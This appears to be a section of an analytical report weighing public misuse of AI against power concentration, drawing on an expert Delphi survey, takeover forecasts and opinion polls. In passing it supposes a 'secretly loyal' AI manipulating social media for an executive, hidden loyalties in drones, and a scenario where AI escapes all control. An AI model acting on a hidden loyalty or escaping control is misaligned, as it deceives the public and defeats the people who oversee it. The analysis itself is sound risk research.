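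Partners in a restricted release can start fixing their software at once, but most hospitals and water plants are not partners and depend on patches from software makers. Once a patch is published, attackers may be able to find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. A model that is good at exploiting known weaknesses speeds this up, so anyone who installs a patch late may be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

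## Surveys and forecasts that compare the two threats

A survey can compare misuse by the public and control by a few on one scale. Incident counts and model tests can't easily do this, because each measures one kind of danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports such a survey, in which 272 AI experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks.

### How the experts rated the risks

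The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and comments in between. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a well-known colleague, and the comments can clear up misunderstandings about the questions. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw how the others had answered, read their reasons, and could change their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

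The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
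| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | Up to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Up to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Up to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Collapse of democracy worldwide, or authoritarian rule that nobody can undo |

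Suppose an expert gives 10 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 25 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. The average severity is

0.10 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.35,

and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

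### What they concluded

These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
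| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Weapons and cyberattacks score slightly higher than power centralisation on every measure. When the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, a difference of fewer than ten people. Disinformation and influence came third, with 22.1 per cent.

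The experts seem to have expected ordinary precautions to help about equally against power centralisation and against weapons and cyberattacks. Mitigations cut the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation by 7 points out of 18, and from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 out of 21, which is roughly two fifths in each case. One expert did call concentrated power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it. With mitigations, the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation also stays above 10 per cent, while the chance of one from false information drops below it. This is weak evidence that concentrated power is unusually hard to deal with, because false information started at only 12.8 per cent, so a small improvement was enough to bring it below 10, and the researchers chose 10 per cent only as a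 convenient reference point.

The study defines "false information" as wrong or misleading information that AI gives people inadvertently, such as when a chatbot gets a polling date wrong. It puts deliberate disinformation that people spread with AI in a separate category.

### Why the study can't settle the order

The lead of weapons and cyberattacks over power centralisation is much smaller than the uncertainty about it. Each estimate could be off by a little more than 6 points in either direction. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates could be off by about

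√(6.2² + 6.4²) ≈ 9 points.

The 3-point lead is therefore compatible with anything from a 6-point lead for power centralisation to a 12-point lead for weapons and cyberattacks. These intervals show only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, and they would be just as narrow if all the experts were wrong in the same direction.

The groups of experts who rated the two risks also differed. Eighty people claimed expertise in power centralisation and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. Some may have rated both risks, but most of the panel rated neither. People who choose to study a danger may worry about it more than others do. If this tendency is stronger among specialists in one of the two subjects, the comparison reflects who rated each risk as well as how dangerous it is.

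The panel as a whole did not represent the world's population or the AI industry. About 79 per cent of the experts who gave a region were from North America or Europe, and 68 per cent were men. Nearly half of those who named their employer worked at universities, while only nine worked at frontier AI companies and 12 for governments. Of the 826 people the researchers could track from invitation to response, a fifth completed the survey, and they may have been more concerned about AI than those who did not.

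A bigger difficulty is that the categories do not match the two sides of the dispute. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a lone criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware and a state that builds autonomous weapons. "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" includes censorship, which is mostly the work of governments. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could rate it as severe without expecting anyone to seize power. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from malicious people and harm from AI that acts against its makers' wishes. Adding up the categories therefore cannot give separate totals for misuse by the public and misuse by those who control AI.

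The scale treats some very different events as equally bad. It rates a coup in a single country as severe, the same as an attack that kills several hundred thousand people. It rates a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody as catastrophic, the same as a permanent dictatorship over the whole world, which most people would consider far worse. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest that irreversible authoritarian rule might belong with events that kill more than 100 million people. If so, the two threats could have similar chances of "catastrophe" but very different expected harm. That would favour the claim about concentrated power, provided the experts rating it were thinking of permanent dictatorship rather than large financial losses.

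### Whom the experts hold responsible

The experts agreed more about who should act than about how likely a catastrophe is. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and agreed that users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. But they gave users little or moderate responsibility for dealing with the risks, and put most of it on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

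They took this view even of malicious use, where a member of the public may do the harm. One expert compared AI companies to social media platforms, which can stop false stories from spreading more easily than anyone can stop individuals from sharing them. Another disagreed and compared AI to a knife. This expert argued that if the law blamed manufacturers more than attackers, manufacturers would make only blunt knives and attackers would switch to clubs.

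The majority view fits the evidence on sexual deepfakes, where a few developers' choices greatly affected how much abuse followed. But it gives more responsibility to the same companies and governments whose control of AI is the other threat. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, argues that voluntary action by developers will not be enough, because a company that slows down to be careful falls behind its competitors. It calls for enforceable rules. It also notes that risk managers in other fields would usually consider a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable.

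### Forecasts of one person or a small group taking control

Other forecasters have estimated the chance of something much more specific than "power centralisation". Writing for Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, nonplus, in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. (The name is a username on the forum LessWrong.)

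The estimate has two conditions. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, must arrive this century, and someone must solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Anyone who doubts either condition should expect a lower figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and that if it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone solves alignment. The chance of reaching such an outcome by way of both conditions is then

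0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent.

The other 91 per cent is not necessarily safe, because the AI itself might take control if superintelligence arrived before anyone had solved alignment.

Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes through a company leader add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The estimate is a useful corrective to the public argument about concentrated AI, much of which concerns a few rich executives. It also suggests that moving control of AI from companies to governments could increase the danger.

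Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, reports similar guesses from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future. Its members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, if AI itself does not take over. They thought the chance would be higher if it included several people seizing power together. The 8 per cent from Forethought's newsletter falls inside this range, but that estimate allows for a group of up to 24 people, while the AI Futures Project's range is for a single dictator.

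The width of the range is more informative than its middle, because these people work together, had presumably heard one another's arguments, and still differed by a factor of ten. Neither of the group's two earlier, better-known scenarios ended with a chief executive in charge. In one, the AI escaped everyone's control. In the other, the government partly nationalised AI, and the chief executive got only one of several seats on the committee overseeing it.

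A reader who commented on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that an executive could get far by subtle means, such as having a secretly loyal AI manipulate what people see on social media. The reader guessed, with little confidence, that this would multiply the odds of a takeover by ten at most. If the odds started at, say, 1 in 1,000, they would rise only to 1 in 100. The most important number is then the likelihood of a takeover without the secretly loyal AI, and no past case provides it.

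All of these figures are personal judgements. The estimate from Forethought's newsletter combines the author's gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, about smaller questions. Breaking a question into parts can expose an inconsistency or a forgotten obstacle, and it lets a critic object to a single step, but the result is still a guess. The forecasters also work on the danger they are estimating, and people who thought it negligible would probably have chosen another subject.

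The forecasts aren't directly comparable with the Delphi study's 18 per cent for power centralisation. That figure covers a much wider range of outcomes, but only until 2030, and it is not conditional on superintelligence.

### What the polls asked

Pollsters have rarely given the public a clear choice between the two threats. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll dated 30 September, came close. In it, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

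The question shows that more Americans worry about people than about machines, but not whether they worry more about the public or about those in power. The answer "humans" covers presidents and chief executives as well as fraudsters, so someone who fears that a government will use AI to watch its citizens would have given the same answer as someone who fears terrorists.

In the same poll, only 24 per cent of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74 per cent had little or none. 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Support for such standards doesn't show which threat people have in mind, because an independent safety test could check whether a model helps novices make weapons or whether an insider has given it a secret loyalty.

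Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) asked more directly about the power of companies, and the results varied widely with the question. In April, when Americans could pick up to three industries with too much influence over US politics, 34 per cent picked tech and AI companies, compared with 40 per cent for oil and gas companies. In July, 65 per cent of people in closely fought congressional districts agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and use the money to manipulate politics. Another 22 per cent preferred a more positive description.

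The April and July polls asked different questions of different groups of people, so the results don't necessarily show that public opinion hardened. The April question compared AI companies with other unpopular industries, while the July question offered two descriptions, one of them very strongly worded. A person could agree with the strongly worded description because of addictive social media, low taxes on billionaires or political donations, without having any view on who should control frontier models. The July result is good evidence that AI executives are unpopular and that attacking them would be well received in an election campaign, but poor evidence about which threat people think is greater.

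The AP-NORC poll in October found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost everyone can agree with that goal, partly because it doesn't specify which humans should have control. A robot army that obeyed one president without question would be under human control, but it is among the things that people who worry about coups fear most.

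A survey question could easily make either threat rank first through its choice of examples. Most people would probably choose misuse if the options were "criminals using AI to empty people's bank accounts" and "AI companies having too much influence". They would probably choose concentrated power if the options were "a few billionaires controlling what everyone reads and whether they have a job" and "people making fake pictures". Each pair sets a vivid harm against a vague or minor one. A fairer question would compare harms of similar size, such as an attack that cuts off a country's electricity for a month and a government that uses AI to cancel elections. It would also have to state how likely each harm is or ask people to judge that separately.

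Even a perfectly worded poll measures only what people believe. Public opinion should count heavily in deciding which risks a democracy accepts and which powers it allows, but it can't establish how well a model helps a novice grow cells or how hard it would be to build a hidden loyalty into a drone. People's answers are more informative where they have direct experience, as with fraud or job loss.

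### How far to trust the numbers

Recent predictions about AI have often been wrong, and forecasts of what models can do have tended to be too cautious. After only three months, the UK AI Security Institute had to raise its estimate of how fast models were getting better at hacking. Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open models added little risk in finding software flaws also now looks mistaken, as does the AI Now Institute's view that no profitable uses of AI were in sight.

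Forecasts of harm from misuse have tended to be too pessimistic, or at least too early. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected about five times as many novices with AI to succeed in the laboratory trial as did. Many experts also feared that deceptive deepfakes would be widespread in 2024, but AI attack ads appeared in large numbers two years later.

These are a handful of cases and not a random sample, so the pattern may not hold. It makes sense, though, because a developer can improve a model in months, while harm also depends on equipment, defences and other people's decisions, which forecasters can easily forget. Both threats have such requirements, such as a laboratory for a terrorist or, for a would-be dictator, an army that has already handed its weapons to AI. The pattern is therefore a reason to doubt the timing of both kinds of forecast, and it doesn't clearly show which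 threat is greater.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges a related weakness. Its experts know a lot about AI but have no record of accurate predictions, and earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme events much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", who do have such a record. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Much of the gap between these figures and the Delphi study's comes from the definition of catastrophe, since the tournaments required about 800 million deaths and the study only 1 million, or an equivalent loss. The researchers say that their results agree with those of forecasting websites to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard for comparing two threats whose estimates are 3 percentage points apart, because an estimate of 18 per cent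 would meet it even if the true figure were 3 per cent.

Readers can also make the panel sound more alarmed than it was. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the formula from the argument about many users would make at least one catastrophe very likely:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^18 ≈ 0.85, or 85 per cent.

But nobody asked the experts for this figure, and the risks are far from independent. A single cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics at once.

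Waiting until 2030 will do little to show who was right. If no catastrophe of either kind has happened by then, someone who forecast an 18 per cent chance will have given that outcome a probability of 82 per cent, and someone who forecast 21 per cent will have given it 79 per cent. The result would barely favour the first forecast, by a factor of about 1.04 (0.82 ÷ 0.79). Nobody can check a forecast of world dictatorship the way weather forecasters check theirs, by making hundreds of 20 per cent forecasts and seeing whether it rains on about one in five of those days.

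A more practical test would be to ask the same experts whether smaller events will happen within a year or two, such as an army deploying weapons that obey a single official or criminals using AI to shut down a power grid. The researchers suggest asking experts repeatedly as AI improves. The last round of Delphi ratings took place more than a year ago, in November 2025, before any model completed the UK institute's simulated company network, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and before the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model.
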